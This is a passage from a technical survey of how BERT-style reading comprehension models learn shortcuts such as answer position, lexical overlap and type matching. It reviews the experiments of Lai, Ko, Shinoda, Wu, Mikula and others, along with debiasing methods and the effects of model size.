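In other words, making one feature stronger leaves the network responding less to the other.

The paper illustrates this with a small network that sorts points on a plane into two classes. When the classes overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network used both axes. Shifting the points just enough for a straight line to separate the classes made the network use only the horizontal axis. Training longer or changing the optimizer didn't make it use the vertical axis.

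The proof covers two classes, two features, and a very wide network that behaves almost like a linear model. Fine-tuning BERT to choose among hundreds of tokens meets none of these conditions exactly, so the mechanism is plausible but unproven for BERT.

### Pairs of questions with and without a shortcut

To test this on real questions, researchers need to know which ones a shortcut can answer. Lai and colleagues therefore used SQuAD data to make two versions of each question, one that a shortcut can answer and a challenging one that requires recognizing a paraphrase.

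Their first dataset, QWM-Para, is about type matching. It uses questions that begin with "who", "when" or "where", and the researchers built it in four steps:

1. They discarded a question if the sentence with the answer also contained another entity of the right type.
2. They used machine translation to turn the question from English into German, then Chinese, then back into English, which changes much of its wording.
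3. They discarded it if more than 25% of its content words still appeared in the answer sentence.
4. They kept the whole passage for the challenging version. For the shortcut version, they deleted the other sentences that contained an entity of the right type.

In one pair, the translated question asks who was named the "most influential music girl". The passage describes Beyoncé as the most powerful female musician and also mentions someone called Lisa. To choose between them, a model has to match the question's description to the passage's description of Beyoncé. Deleting the sentence about Lisa leaves Beyoncé as the only person in the passage.

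The second dataset, SpM-Para, is about lexical overlap. The researchers kept questions that shared more than 75% of their content words with the answer sentence, and used translation to reword that sentence instead of the question. The challenging version contains only the reworded sentence. The shortcut version contains both the reworded sentence and the original, so a model can find the answer through either. The researchers shuffled the sentences in both versions so that a model couldn't use two adjacent answer sentences as a clue.

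QWM-Para has 7,072 pairs and SpM-Para has 8,514. The researchers checked 20 pairs from each by hand and found that 76 of the 80 questions were answerable. The shortcut worked for 36 of the 40 shortcut versions. Paraphrasing was necessary for 30 of the 36 answerable challenging versions, and the other six could be answered without it.

### What happens as shortcut questions become more common

Lai and colleagues trained BiDAF and BERT-base on mixtures containing 0% to 90% shortcut questions. They tested each model separately on challenging and shortcut questions and averaged the results over five runs.

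On QWM-Para, BiDAF's F1 on challenging questions fell from 69 to 55 as the share of shortcut questions in training rose from 0% to 90%. Its F1 on shortcut questions changed much less. BERT scored higher overall, but its score on challenging questions also fell substantially. Both models showed the same pattern on SpM-Para.

One test question is "When did Luther graduate?" The passage says that he entered the University of Erfurt in 1501 and received his master's degree in 1506. BiDAF answered 1506 after training on challenging questions alone. When more than 70% of its training questions were shortcut questions, it correctly identified the answer type as a date but failed to connect "graduate" with the degree.

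The training set in this experiment stayed the same size, so every added shortcut question replaced a challenging one. At 90% shortcut questions, only about 630 of QWM-Para's 6,306 training questions were challenging. BiDAF may have done worse because the shortcut questions interfered with its learning, or because it had fewer examples of paraphrasing. Training on the 630 challenging questions alone would help separate these explanations, but the researchers don't report doing so.

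Both models also did much better on shortcut questions even when their training included none. Lai and colleagues suspected that the models had learned to guess among the entities of the right type, which always works when there is only one. To prevent this, they made a variant that replaced the entities in the challenging passages with random people, times and places. "Beyoncé" might become "America", so the word "who" no longer helps find the answer.

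After training only on challenging questions of this kind, both models scored about the same on the two versions, so the original gap probably came from guessing by type. Even with that option removed, the gap still widened as the share of shortcut questions in the training data increased.

### How quickly BERT learns each kind of question

The researchers next trained BERT on one kind of question at a time to see which was easier to fit. They used a random sample of 1,000 pairs because BERT learned the full sets too quickly to compare. They measured F1 on the training questions themselves.

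On QWM-Para, BERT reached an F1 of 90% after 250 steps on shortcut questions and 350 steps on challenging ones. At six questions per step, that is about one and a half passes through the data for the shortcut questions and a little over two for the challenging ones. The difference is modest, so BERT can probably fit the challenging questions without much trouble when trained on them alone.

Lai and colleagues also limited how much information reached the output layer by blocking some of the 768 units in BERT's last hidden layer. BERT reached 91% F1 on the shortcut questions with 96 units, but needed 384 on the challenging ones. One question asks for the Portuguese name of the place where Brazil's president lives. When the Palácio da Alvorada was the only location in the passage, BERT found it with 48 units. When the passage included another location, BERT needed all 768 to answer correctly.

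This is a rough measure of how much of the network a skill requires. Blocking units in the last layer leaves the earlier layers intact, and those could still do most of the computation. The researchers also stopped training after 400 steps, only 50 more than BERT had needed to reach 90% on the challenging questions with every unit available. Some of the smaller versions might have caught up with more training.

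The shortcut versions of the questions could also be easier for a model that uses no shortcut. In QWM-Para, the researchers deleted sentences from the shortcut passages, leaving fewer spans to choose from. In SpM-Para, the answer appears in two sentences instead of one, and the training loss counts both as correct.

### The gap between the two kinds during training

To see which kind of question a single model learns first, Lai and colleagues trained models on mixtures with 10% or 90% shortcut questions and tracked the difference in F1 between shortcut and challenging test questions. In every case, F1 on shortcut questions rose much faster at first, so the gap widened.

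How much BiDAF went on to improve on challenging questions depended on the share of shortcut questions in its training data. When it trained on QWM-Para with 10% shortcut questions, the gap between its F1 on shortcut and challenging questions peaked at 27 points and then narrowed to 24, while its F1 on challenging questions rose above 60%. With 90% shortcut questions, BiDAF learned the shortcut within about 300 steps. Over the next 800 steps, its F1 stayed at about 85% on shortcut questions and hardly changed on challenging ones.

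Across the eight combinations of model, dataset and mixture, the gap narrowed slightly in three of the four with few shortcut questions and in one of the four with many. It stayed almost flat in the other four. A narrowing of three points is small compared with the gap that remained.

The order is clearer in single questions. SpM-Para includes a question about why certain defections occur. BERT, trained with 10% shortcut questions, correctly answered the version with the original wording after 380 steps, but didn't correctly answer the version about what "errors are caused by" until step 630.

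Lai and colleagues suggest that gradient-based training takes the easiest way to reduce the total loss. Their results fit this explanation, but they measured scores rather than gradients.

### Answers that are always in the first sentence

Neither dataset tests whether a model learns where in the passage answers usually are. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Look at the First Sentence*. They trained BERT-base on the 28,263 SQuAD questions whose answers are in the first sentence of the passage, then tested it on the ordinary development set, where only about a third of answers are in the first sentence.

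| Training data | F1 |
|---|---|
| All 87,599 questions | 88.6 |
| 28,263 questions chosen at random | 85.1 |
| 28,263 questions with the answer in the first sentence | 37.5 |
| The same questions, with passages cut to the first sentence | 81.2 |
| The same questions, with the passage's sentences shuffled | 81.9 |

The smaller training set accounts for only a few points of the drop from 88.6 to 37.5. The biased model still had an F1 of 85.8 on development questions with the answer in the first sentence, but only 12.1 on the others.

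Cutting the training passages to one sentence raised the score to 81.2, even though the model had less text to learn from. The first-sentence questions must therefore have contained enough information to teach BERT to find answers elsewhere. With full passages, every word after the first sentence was a wrong answer in training, so the loss pushed down the scores of all later positions. Cutting the passages removed those positions, and shuffling the sentences placed some of the correct answers there.

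The bias also appeared when training answers came from later sentences. BERT's F1 was 43.1 after training only on answers in the second sentence, 52.9 for the third and 58.0 for the fourth. The scores rose even though the training sets got smaller. Ko and colleagues attribute this to later sentences starting at less consistent positions across passages. They also found position bias in NewsQA and Natural Questions.

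A position rule is probably easy for BERT to learn because each token's input vector already contains its position. Type matching requires combining the question word with the candidate's type, and lexical overlap requires comparing words in the question and the passage. A rule that favors early tokens doesn't depend on the question. This explanation fits BERT's design, but Ko and colleagues didn't test it directly.

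A model doesn't always adopt a shortcut that is easy to learn. After training on all of SQuAD, BERT's F1 was 88.7 for answers in the first sentence and 88.6 for the others. The full data contained enough answers in later sentences that always answering from the first would often have been wrong.

*Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) also emphasizes the training data. It studies search models, including one based on BERT, that compare vectors for queries and documents. It explains their position bias as a shortcut they learn when relevant text in the training data tends to appear in the same place.

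*Make Position Uninformative* (2026) adds that the placement of distractors matters. If the documents that most resemble an answer usually come first, an answer-like document in an early position is less likely to be the right one. A model can then learn to discount early positions, even if the correct document is equally likely to appear anywhere.

### Three shortcuts in the same training set

Shinoda and colleagues compared answer position with lexical overlap and type matching. They trained BERT-base and RoBERTa-base only on questions that all three shortcuts could answer:

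- The answer was in the first sentence.
- The answer was in the sentence that shared the longest run of words with the question.
- The answer was the only named entity of its type in the passage.

They then tested the models on questions where just one of the three shortcuts worked. For example, in the test for position, the answer was in the first sentence, but another sentence matched the question better and the passage contained a second entity of the right type.

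Throughout training, both models scored highest on the questions that only the position shortcut could answer, on both SQuAD and Natural Questions. Most of the improvement came in the first several hundred steps. The models also did better on questions that only lexical overlap or only type matching could answer than on questions that none of the three shortcuts could answer, which suggests that they had learned a mixture of shortcuts.

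The mixture makes the results harder to interpret. A model that has learned to choose an entity of the right type in the first sentence would do well on many questions in the position test, because the second entity is often in a later sentence. It would do badly on the type test, where the answer is never in the first sentence. A model may therefore score low on the type test even if it has learned type matching, because its bias toward the first sentence overrides it.

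Early in training, models did better on multiple-choice questions they could answer by choosing the option that shared the most words with the passage and question. By the end, they relied more on particular words that were common in correct options. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that self-attention can recognize shared words from the start, while models need hundreds of training steps to learn which words are common in correct options.

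### Loss landscapes and description lengths

To investigate why the models preferred position, the researchers looked at the loss around different solutions. They trained separate models on questions where only one shortcut worked, and treated each as an example of that shortcut. Then they moved each model's parameters θ by varying amounts along two random directions u and v, and computed

L(a, b) = loss(θ + a·u + b·v)

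on the questions that all three shortcuts could answer.

The loss was lower around the position model and stayed low over a wider area. If more combinations of parameters give a low loss, training may be more likely to reach one of them. But the comparison is visual, and two random directions show very little of a network with 110 million parameters. The comparison also doesn't follow the path that training takes, so it can't establish that the flatter area caused the preference.

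The researchers' other measure, minimum description length, does give numbers. It is the number of bits needed to communicate all the correct answers to someone who already has the questions and passages. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of p, communicating that answer takes −log₂ p bits, which is one bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.07 bits when p is 0.95.

They estimated the total by splitting the data into 11 blocks of increasing size. They used a uniform distribution for the first block, then trained a new model on the blocks so far to predict the next one:

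L = Σ_i Σ_(n in block i+1) −log₂ p_θi(y_n | x_n)

Here θ_i are the parameters after training on the first i blocks, x_n is a question with its passage, and y_n is its answer. A model that learns quickly predicts the later answers well, so the total is small.

The table gives the results in thousands of bits for data where only one shortcut works. Each SQuAD set had 1,400 questions and each Natural Questions set had 4,000, so only figures for the same dataset are comparable.

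| Shortcut that works | BERT, SQuAD | RoBERTa, SQuAD | BERT, Natural Questions | RoBERTa, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position | 4.65 | 4.22 | 6.28 | 5.37 |
| Lexical overlap | 4.94 | 3.73 | 12.24 | 9.08 |
| Type matching | 5.75 | 4.52 | 11.76 | 8.83 |

For BERT on SQuAD, this comes to about 3.3 bits per question with the position shortcut, 3.5 with overlap and 4.1 with type. The difference between position and overlap is small compared with the variation between runs, which had standard deviations of 120 and 240 bits. RoBERTa learned the SQuAD questions most easily when the overlap shortcut worked.

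The evidence is much stronger on Natural Questions, where both models needed far fewer bits for position than for the other two shortcuts. Overall, answer position was the easiest of the three to learn, but whether overlap or type came second depended on the dataset.

### How the two sets of experiments fit together

Lai and colleagues found that BERT learns type matching quickly, but Shinoda and colleagues found it harder to learn than position. These results are compatible because Lai and colleagues compared each shortcut with paraphrasing, not with the other shortcut, while Shinoda and colleagues compared shortcuts with one another and did not test paraphrasing separately.

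Together, these results suggest that BERT first learns to use position, if position helps predict the answer in the training data, then overlap and type matching, and paraphrasing last. No single experiment has tested this whole order. The number of steps on QWM-Para also can't be compared with the description lengths, because the questions and measures differ.

A model's preferred shortcut may also vary from one training run to another. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, trained small transformers on artificial documents that state a value, repeat it several times and later replace it with a new one. The models had to give the current value, which was always both the latest and the rarest. All 75 runs they analyzed reached at least 99.9% accuracy.

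Liao and Liang then edited the documents so that the current value was no longer the rarest. With one training setting, three runs that differed only in random seed behaved consistently with a rarity rule on 10%, 48% and 98% of the documents. If two rules always agree in training, the loss doesn't favor either one. Shinoda and colleagues averaged over five runs, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

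The same models first copied the value at a fixed distance from the end of the document. That rule could be right for at most a third of the documents, and for only 6% in some settings, yet the models followed it, sometimes for thousands of steps, before learning to look up the value. A model can therefore learn a shortcut first even when the shortcut usually fails. Here its errors kept the loss high, and the models eventually abandoned it.

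### Whether a few unsolved questions are enough

Lai and colleagues propose that when 90% of the training questions have a shortcut, the few left unsolved aren't enough to get a model to learn paraphrasing. They call this a guess, and the earlier calculation makes its strongest form doubtful, because even 10% of the questions can supply about half of the remaining training signal.

Results from another task suggest that far fewer can be enough. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A common shortcut is to answer yes when the sentences share most of their words. Only 727 of the 393,000 training examples clearly contradicted this shortcut, because the second sentence didn't follow from the first even though all its words appeared there.

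On a test where the shortcut is right for only half of the examples, BERT-base reached 62.5% accuracy, compared with 49.9% for the same network without pretraining. When the researchers removed the training examples that most contradicted the shortcut, most of the pretrained models fell to about chance. Removing the same number of random examples did not cause this drop, so the models had been learning from the rare exceptions.

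Accuracy on the exceptions leveled off around the tenth pass through the data, while accuracy on all examples leveled off at about the fifth. Lai and colleagues trained BERT for only three passes, so their models might have improved on the challenging questions with more training.

A small number of exceptions isn't always enough, however. When Tu and colleagues trained models to recognize paraphrases, 247 training pairs used the same words but had different meanings. On a test made of such pairs, BERT-base scored 36.1% with pretraining and 40.6% without it. These pairs had longer and more complex sentences, and models needed many more examples to learn them. A model probably needs more exceptions when they are harder to learn.

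The challenging questions could also fail to teach paraphrasing if the model memorizes their answers. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier on data where a misleading feature agreed with the correct label 90% of the time. When the examples had no distinguishing details, the classifier learned the misleading feature first, then switched to the reliable one to get the exceptions right. When each example also had its own random details, the classifier used those to memorize the exceptions. Its training loss fell to zero, and it continued to rely on the misleading feature for new examples.

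In that case the exceptions had enough influence to change the model, but the model learned the wrong thing from them. BERT could do the same with 630 challenging questions, for instance by memorizing that a particular passage about Luther goes with 1506. Lai and colleagues' gap curves can't rule this out because they show scores on test questions.

The loss on the challenging training questions would help explain a flat test score. If the loss stayed high, the training signal from those questions was too weak or the training was too short. If it fell close to zero, the model memorized the answers or learned some other rule that didn't carry over to new passages. Researchers could also add shortcut questions while keeping the number of challenging questions fixed, to check whether the shortcut questions themselves do any harm.

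## Changing the data or the training to remove the shortcuts

If a model learns to use the whole question mainly from examples that the shortcuts can't answer, the simplest remedy is to add more of those examples to the training data. Researchers have also changed the training method so that questions a shortcut can answer have less weight.

### The share of anti-shortcut examples

Shinoda and colleagues tested how many anti-shortcut examples BERT-base needs by raising their share of a fixed-size training set of 5,000 SQuAD questions from 0% to 100%. They did this separately for answer position, lexical overlap and type matching, then compared F1 on the questions that could and couldn't be answered with each shortcut.

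For position, the two scores were equal when 70% of the training answers were outside the first sentence. Above 70%, the score on first-sentence answers fell. For overlap and type matching, BERT did better on the shortcut examples at almost every share, so changing the training mixture wasn't enough to close the gap.

The 70% figure is close to SQuAD's own mixture, in which about 68% of training answers are outside the first sentence. This match fits the earlier result that BERT has no position gap after training on all of SQuAD.

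Extra candidates make a question harder for any reader, so the gap that remained for type matching doesn't prove that BERT was still using the shortcut. Shinoda and colleagues did not compare human scores on their two groups of questions, which would have shown how much of the gap to expect from the added difficulty alone.

### Questions without an answer

Training on questions that the passage doesn't answer, as in SQuAD 2.0, also makes the only date in a passage a less reliable clue to the answer. For example, "When did Luther marry?" might be paired with a passage whose only date is when he received his degree. The model should then decline to answer rather than pick that date.

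This makes "no answer" a second candidate in every passage. Suppose half of the "when" questions about passages with one date have no answer, and a model uses only the question word and the date. The best it can do is give the date and "no answer" a probability of 0.5 each, for a loss of about 0.69 on every question. To reduce the loss further, it has to use other information from the question or passage.

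Training on unanswerable questions can teach a model another shortcut. Crowdworkers wrote SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions to resemble answerable ones, often by adding a negation or swapping a name. Sen and Saffari found that most SQuAD 2.0 questions containing "n't" or "never" have no answer, so a model can learn to abstain when it sees a negation. It can also learn to abstain when a name in the question is missing from the passage, which it can detect through lexical overlap. The model could then pick the only date whenever neither clue is present, without checking what happened on that date.

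Name-swapping tests by Welbl and colleagues suggest that training on unanswerable questions helps only partly. In their smaller search, the swaps caused BERT to err about half as often on SQuAD 2.0, which adds such questions, as on SQuAD 1.1.

### Questions written to fool a model

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) asked people to write questions that a model would get wrong, with the model trying to answer as they wrote. This gave the writers a reason to avoid questions a shortcut could answer, which ordinary question writers don't have. If the model answers correctly by picking the only date in a passage, the writers have to ask about something else or find a passage with several dates.

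The resulting dataset, AdversarialQA, is hard for models trained on SQuAD. Mikula and colleagues report that BERT-base trained on SQuAD scored 29.8 F1 on it, compared with 67.8 on Natural Questions.

They also trained RoBERTa-large on either SQuAD or AdversarialQA and tested both versions on SQuAD. One test compared questions whose answer is close to a word from the question with questions whose answer is farther away. The gap in exact match between the two groups was 4.8 points after training on SQuAD, 1.7 after training on AdversarialQA, and 0.3 for people.

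However, the AdversarialQA model was also less accurate on the harder of the two groups, with 80.1% exact match against 82.4% for the other model. Some loss is expected, since the other model had trained on questions from the same source as the test. But the paper also cites evidence that models trained on adversarial questions can do worse on other datasets, and that these questions introduce their own biases.

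Contrast sets, proposed in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Artzi and colleagues, 2020), apply a similar idea to testing. An expert makes a small change to a test example, usually one that changes the correct answer. For the passage that says Luther enrolled in 1501 and completed his degree in 1506, the expert could change "When did Luther graduate?" to "When did Luther enroll?" A model that gives the same date both times gets only one question right, so it gets no credit for the pair if scoring requires both answers to be correct.

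Pairs like this could also be useful for training. Type matching gives the same output for both questions, so it can't bring the loss on both close to zero.

### Generated and reworded questions

Neural networks can generate questions by the million without the expense of writing them by hand, but Shinoda and colleagues found in their study of lexical overlap that generated questions can make a dataset more biased. They examined four question generators trained on SQuAD, and the questions from all four shared more words with the passage than SQuAD's own questions do.

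One passage says that the iPod has been accepted as a business device as well as an entertainment device. The human-written question asks in what other arena iPods have found use "aside from recreational use", and four of its 14 words are in the passage. A question generator instead produced a question about what kind of device the iPod has been accepted as, and seven of that question's 11 words are in the passage. Developers usually judge generators by how closely their output matches the wording of SQuAD's questions. SQuAD's questions already share many words with their passages, so copying from the passage helps a generator score well.

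The researchers added between 432,000 and 1.2 million generated questions to BERT's training. They tested four question generators with two sizes of BERT on two evaluation sets. On questions with little overlap, exact match fell in nine of the 16 comparisons, though most of the generators improved BERT-base on questions with more overlap. BERT had answered the question about the BBC's studios correctly, but after training with questions from either of two generators, it chose the 1932 date, as a model relying on overlap would.

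Replacing words with synonyms worked better. For each SQuAD training question, the researchers replaced the words it shared with the passage, except very common ones, with random synonyms from WordNet. They kept the new question if it overlapped less with the passage, and ended up with about 70,000 questions. Some are awkward, such as "How many text file remain classified?"

With these questions added, BERT-base's exact match on low-overlap test questions rose from 70.9% to 73.6%, while its overall score stayed at 73.1%. It also corrected its answer to the question about the Foxconn suicides, from 2009 to 2010. BERT-large gained only half a point on the low-overlap test questions and lost 1.4 points on the others.

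Rewording questions with synonyms reduces their lexical overlap with the passage but doesn't prevent type matching, because a "when" question still asks for a date and the passage still contains the same number of dates.

### Multiplying by a bias model

If the data stays the same, training can instead give the model less credit for answers that a shortcut would have found. The product of experts does this with two models. The bias model is one that can use only a shortcut, and the main model is the one the researchers want to keep. If p(i) is the probability the main model gives to candidate i, and b(i) is the bias model's, the combined probability is

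p̂(i) = p(i) × b(i) / Σ_j p(j) × b(j)

Training adjusts only the main model to reduce −log p̂ for the correct answer. At test time the bias model is dropped, and p alone determines the answer.

In a simplified example, the two dates in the Luther passage are the only candidate answers to the question "When did Luther graduate?" The bias model measures overlap and scores 1501 higher because it is closer to the name "Luther". The main model initially scores both dates equally.

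| | Bias model | Main model | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1501 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 1506 (correct) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The loss is −log 0.2, or 1.61, compared with 0.69 for the main model alone. The size of the gradient on the correct date's score is 1 minus its combined probability, so it rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The main model has to give 1506 a probability of 0.8 on its own just to make the combined probabilities equal.

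For "When did Luther enroll?", the bias model's top answer, 1501, is correct, so the loss is only 0.22 and the push falls to 0.2. Training therefore shifts weight from questions that lexical overlap answers correctly to those it answers incorrectly.

A bias model for type matching, by contrast, gives both dates the same probability, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. It does affect training on passages with one date. Suppose it gives that date a probability of 0.95, and the main model still gives all 21 spans the same probability. The combined probability of the date is then 0.95. The push on its score is therefore 0.05, instead of the 0.95 it would be without the bias model, so questions with one date have little influence on training.

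Knowing that "when" asks for a date is useful, but the bias model supplies that information during training, so the main model gets less training signal to learn it. Once the bias model is removed, the main model may answer with something that isn't a date.

*Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) introduces Learned-Mixin, a method in which the network calculates how much weight to give the bias model for each question. It replaces b(i) in the formula with b(i)^g, where g is a number of zero or more that the network calculates from the question and passage. If g is 0, the bias model has no effect, so the loss includes an extra term to keep this from happening too often.

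For question answering, they used BiDAF as the main model and a bias model that scores shared words, giving more weight to rare ones. Their remedy therefore targeted lexical overlap, not type matching. Wu and colleagues include it among methods that improve scores on adversarial tests for the targeted bias but lower scores on the original data.

### Weighting questions by several shortcuts

To avoid that loss, Wu and colleagues built a method that accounts for several shortcuts at once. Its four bias models are the three restricted models they had used to measure the question-word, no-question and overlap shortcuts, plus a small, shallow network. They also trained an ordinary BERT-base model as a teacher.

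For each training question, bias model k gets a score β_k. This is the probability it gives to the correct answer if it chooses that answer, and 0 otherwise. The question's overall bias weight is

w = min over k of [(1 − EM_k / EM_teacher) × β_k]

where EM is a model's exact match on the dataset. The first factor reduces the weight of very common shortcuts, because discounting every question they can answer would leave too little to learn from.

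In knowledge distillation, the new model, called the student, learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities instead of a single marked answer. One version multiplies the loss on each question by 1 − w. Another, confidence regularization, raises the teacher's probabilities to the power 1 − w and rescales them to sum to 1. If the teacher gives two dates 0.9 and 0.1 and w is 0.6, the student's targets become about 0.71 and 0.29, so it learns to be less confident.

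The table gives exact match for BERT-base trained on Natural Questions. The last three rows use confidence regularization.

| Training | Natural Questions | Average of six other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.7 | 34.0 |
| Discounting the question-word shortcut | 61.1 | 35.6 |
| Discounting the overlap shortcut | 58.3 | 34.3 |
| Discounting questions all four bias models answer | 65.0 | 36.4 |

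Discounting the question-word shortcut, the one closest to type matching, raised the average score on the other datasets by 1.6 points but lowered the score on Natural Questions by 2.6 points. The method with four bias models improved both scores.

The gains were smaller with SQuAD as the training set. Exact match rose from 79.2% to 79.4% on SQuAD and from an average of 38.2% to 39.0% on the other datasets. That average includes a gain of 2.7 points on questions about film plots and a loss of 2.8 points on biomedical questions. The method also didn't help on a dataset of artificial questions about relations between entities. The overlap model alone could answer 58% of those questions, so a model that relied less on overlap had little to gain.

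Fewer shortcuts probably don't explain all of the improvement. Because the formula takes the minimum, a question loses influence only if all four bias models get it right, which happened on only 3.4% of SQuAD's training questions. Distillation also matters by itself. When Wu and colleagues replaced the teacher's probabilities with the marked answers in the loss-weighting version, exact match on the other datasets fell by 1.95 points, more than the 1.72 points the whole method had gained. By F1, about 0.6 points of the gain remained.

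### Measuring the reliance that remains

A model can score higher on other datasets without relying less on a shortcut, because the shortcut may work on those datasets too. Mikula and colleagues therefore measured reliance separately, using the gap in exact match between two groups of SQuAD questions.

To allow for chance, they scored 100 samples of 800 questions from each group. They took a low estimate for the better group (the 2.5th percentile of its scores) and subtracted a high estimate for the worse group (the 97.5th percentile). If the better group's estimates run from 80% to 85% and the worse group's from 70% to 75%, the gap is 5 points. If the ranges overlapped, they counted the gap as zero.

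They tried three remedies on BERT-base, targeting one feature at a time. The first, resampling, repeats questions from the smaller group until both groups are equally common in training. The other two were their own versions of Learned-Mixin and confidence regularization. The table shows the remaining gap in points for the three features closest to overlap and type matching.

| Feature | Ordinary training | Resampling | Learned-Mixin | Confidence regularization | People |
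|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from answer to question words | 8.6 | 6.7 | 9.3 | 9.7 | 0.3 |
| Number of shared words | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Number of entities of the expected type | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

Only resampling, the simplest remedy, reduced all three gaps. None of the remedies brought the distance gap anywhere near the human level.

Learned-Mixin has a gap of zero in the last row because its scores fell on both groups, and fell more on the better one. Exact match on the worse group dropped from 78.6% to 75.6%. The researchers warn that a model can reduce its gap this way, and they report the worse group's score alongside the gap.

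The last row is also an imperfect test of picking the only date. In Mikula and colleagues' appendix, the threshold for this feature is zero, which separates questions where the software found no entity of the expected type from those where it found at least one. A passage with one date and a passage with four are therefore in the same group.

Methods often improved either the gap or the scores on other datasets, but not both. Confidence regularization aimed at word distance raised F1 by 7.5 points on Natural Questions and by an average of 2.8 points over three datasets, but the gap it was meant to reduce grew by 1.1. Learned-Mixin closed the entity gap but lost 9.5 points on Natural Questions. Resampling for entities modestly improved both, narrowing the gap and raising scores on the three datasets by 0.3 to 1.5 points.

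One explanation is that the datasets share shortcuts. RoBERTa-large had an entity gap of 5.4 points on SQuAD when trained on Natural Questions, compared with 0.9 when trained on SQuAD. This fits the earlier finding that Natural Questions is unusually easy to answer from the question word. A model can probably improve its score there by relying more on answer types.

These comparisons may be unfair to the two more complex methods. Mikula and colleagues chose their settings using word distance and kept them for the other features, although the best settings varied. Their bias models also often gave one answer a probability close to 1. When that answer is correct, a product of experts leaves the main model almost nothing to learn from the question, so they had to scale the bias models' probabilities down. They also trained each model only once.

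The complex methods were also slower to train. Confidence regularization took 20,000 to 30,000 steps and Learned-Mixin took 60,000 to 100,000, compared with up to 10,000 for ordinary training and resampling.

### Two methods from 2026

*Enhancing the QA Model through a Multi-domain Debiasing Framework* (Wang and Lee, 2026) applied the method of Wu and colleagues to ELECTRA-small, a compact relative of BERT, using the bias weights they had already calculated. It tested the model on Jia and Liang's distractor sentences. The table gives the F1 scores.

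| Training | SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, SQuAD only | 85.9 | 59.4 | 69.1 |
| Debiased, SQuAD only | 86.5 | 60.4 | 70.4 |
| Debiased, five datasets | 87.4 | 62.0 | 71.5 |

All the scores improved, but the gap between the scores on the original questions and on AddSent narrowed only from 26.5 points to 25.4. Wang and Lee did not train an ordinary model on the same five datasets, so part of the gain in the last row could have come from the extra data.

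They also sorted 100 of the original model's errors by hand and attributed 61 to word matching. Debiasing corrected seven of the 100 errors, including four of the 61. In one of the word-matching errors, the model answered "Chicago" when asked where Super Bowl 50 took place, because an added sentence said that "Champ Bowl 40" took place there. Type matching could also have contributed, since Chicago is a place.

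A more general approach is to detect shortcuts from the gradients during training, without naming them in advance. In *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a training example a higher score if its gradient points in a different direction from the gradient on a separate validation set, because learning from it then does little for the validation questions. An example also scores higher if most of its gradient comes from the final answer instead of the reasoning steps before it. The method gives high-scoring examples less weight and removes parts of their gradients.

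In one of their tasks, a model has to decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10. In 70% of the training examples, the label instead follows a shortcut based on whether the first number is at least 5. On test examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, ordinary training reached 3.2% accuracy and the new method reached 95.8%. Across three such tasks, the averages were 19.4% and 87.9%.

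These results come from a transformer with 3.2 million parameters, about 3% the size of BERT-base, and from artificial tasks with 2,000 training examples each. Every validation example also followed the true rule, so the method had clean evidence of what to learn. To apply the method to reading comprehension, researchers would first have to collect questions that the shortcuts can't answer.

The second sign would not help detect shortcuts in a model like BERT. An extractive model marks a span and produces no reasoning steps, so all of its gradient comes from the answer, whether or not it used a shortcut.

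## How model size, pretraining and generated answers change the behaviour

Most of the evidence so far comes from BERT-base trained on SQuAD. Later models have more parameters, are pretrained on more text, and often generate an answer instead of selecting a span from the passage. These changes usually come together, so comparing an old model with a new one rarely shows which change affected the behaviour.

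### More pretraining and more parameters

RoBERTa is useful for studying pretraining because it has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained on a larger collection of news, books, stories and web text. RoBERTa-large did much better than BERT-large on the edited coreference passages.

In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) compared the two models at two sizes on the task Tu and colleagues used, judging whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences in each test pair shared most of their words, so a model relying on overlap would always answer yes and be right for only half the pairs. The table gives percentage accuracy after one and six passes through the training data.

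| Model | Passes | Shortcut right | Shortcut wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 97.3 | 3.6 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 62.0 | 43.5 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 91.1 | 27.6 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 99.4 | 9.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 98.0 | 76.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 99.8 | 81.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 99.6 | 92.4 |

More pretraining and more parameters both improved performance on questions where the shortcut fails. Accuracy on ordinary test data showed little of this improvement, ranging only from 83.8% to 89.3% across the models.

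Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on the shortcut by the difference between the two columns, which overstates the benefit of longer training for BERT-base. The difference fell by 75 points, but mainly because the model got worse where the shortcut works. Its average over the two halves rose only from about 50% to 53%, close to guessing, because it had largely stopped following the shortcut without learning much to replace it. RoBERTa-base's average rose much more, from about 55% to 87%.

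The researchers suspect that larger models start out better at learning from rare examples. They measured each pretrained model's perplexity on 3,000 new sentences. Perplexity is lower when a model gives the actual words a higher probability. BERT-large's perplexity was 4% lower than BERT-base's on the most typical sentences and 15% lower on the most unusual ones. For RoBERTa, the differences were 8% and 33%. Exceptions to a shortcut are also rare in training data, so the same ability could help models learn from them, but the experiment didn't test this.

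### ALSQA, a test with high overlap

Bandel and colleagues built ALSQA, a set of 365 reading comprehension questions. Crowdworkers reworded SQuAD 2.0 questions that shared few words with their passages so that they shared more, without changing the meaning. About half of the questions have no answer in the passage, so a model that treats shared words as a sign of an answer should do well on the answerable half and badly on the rest.

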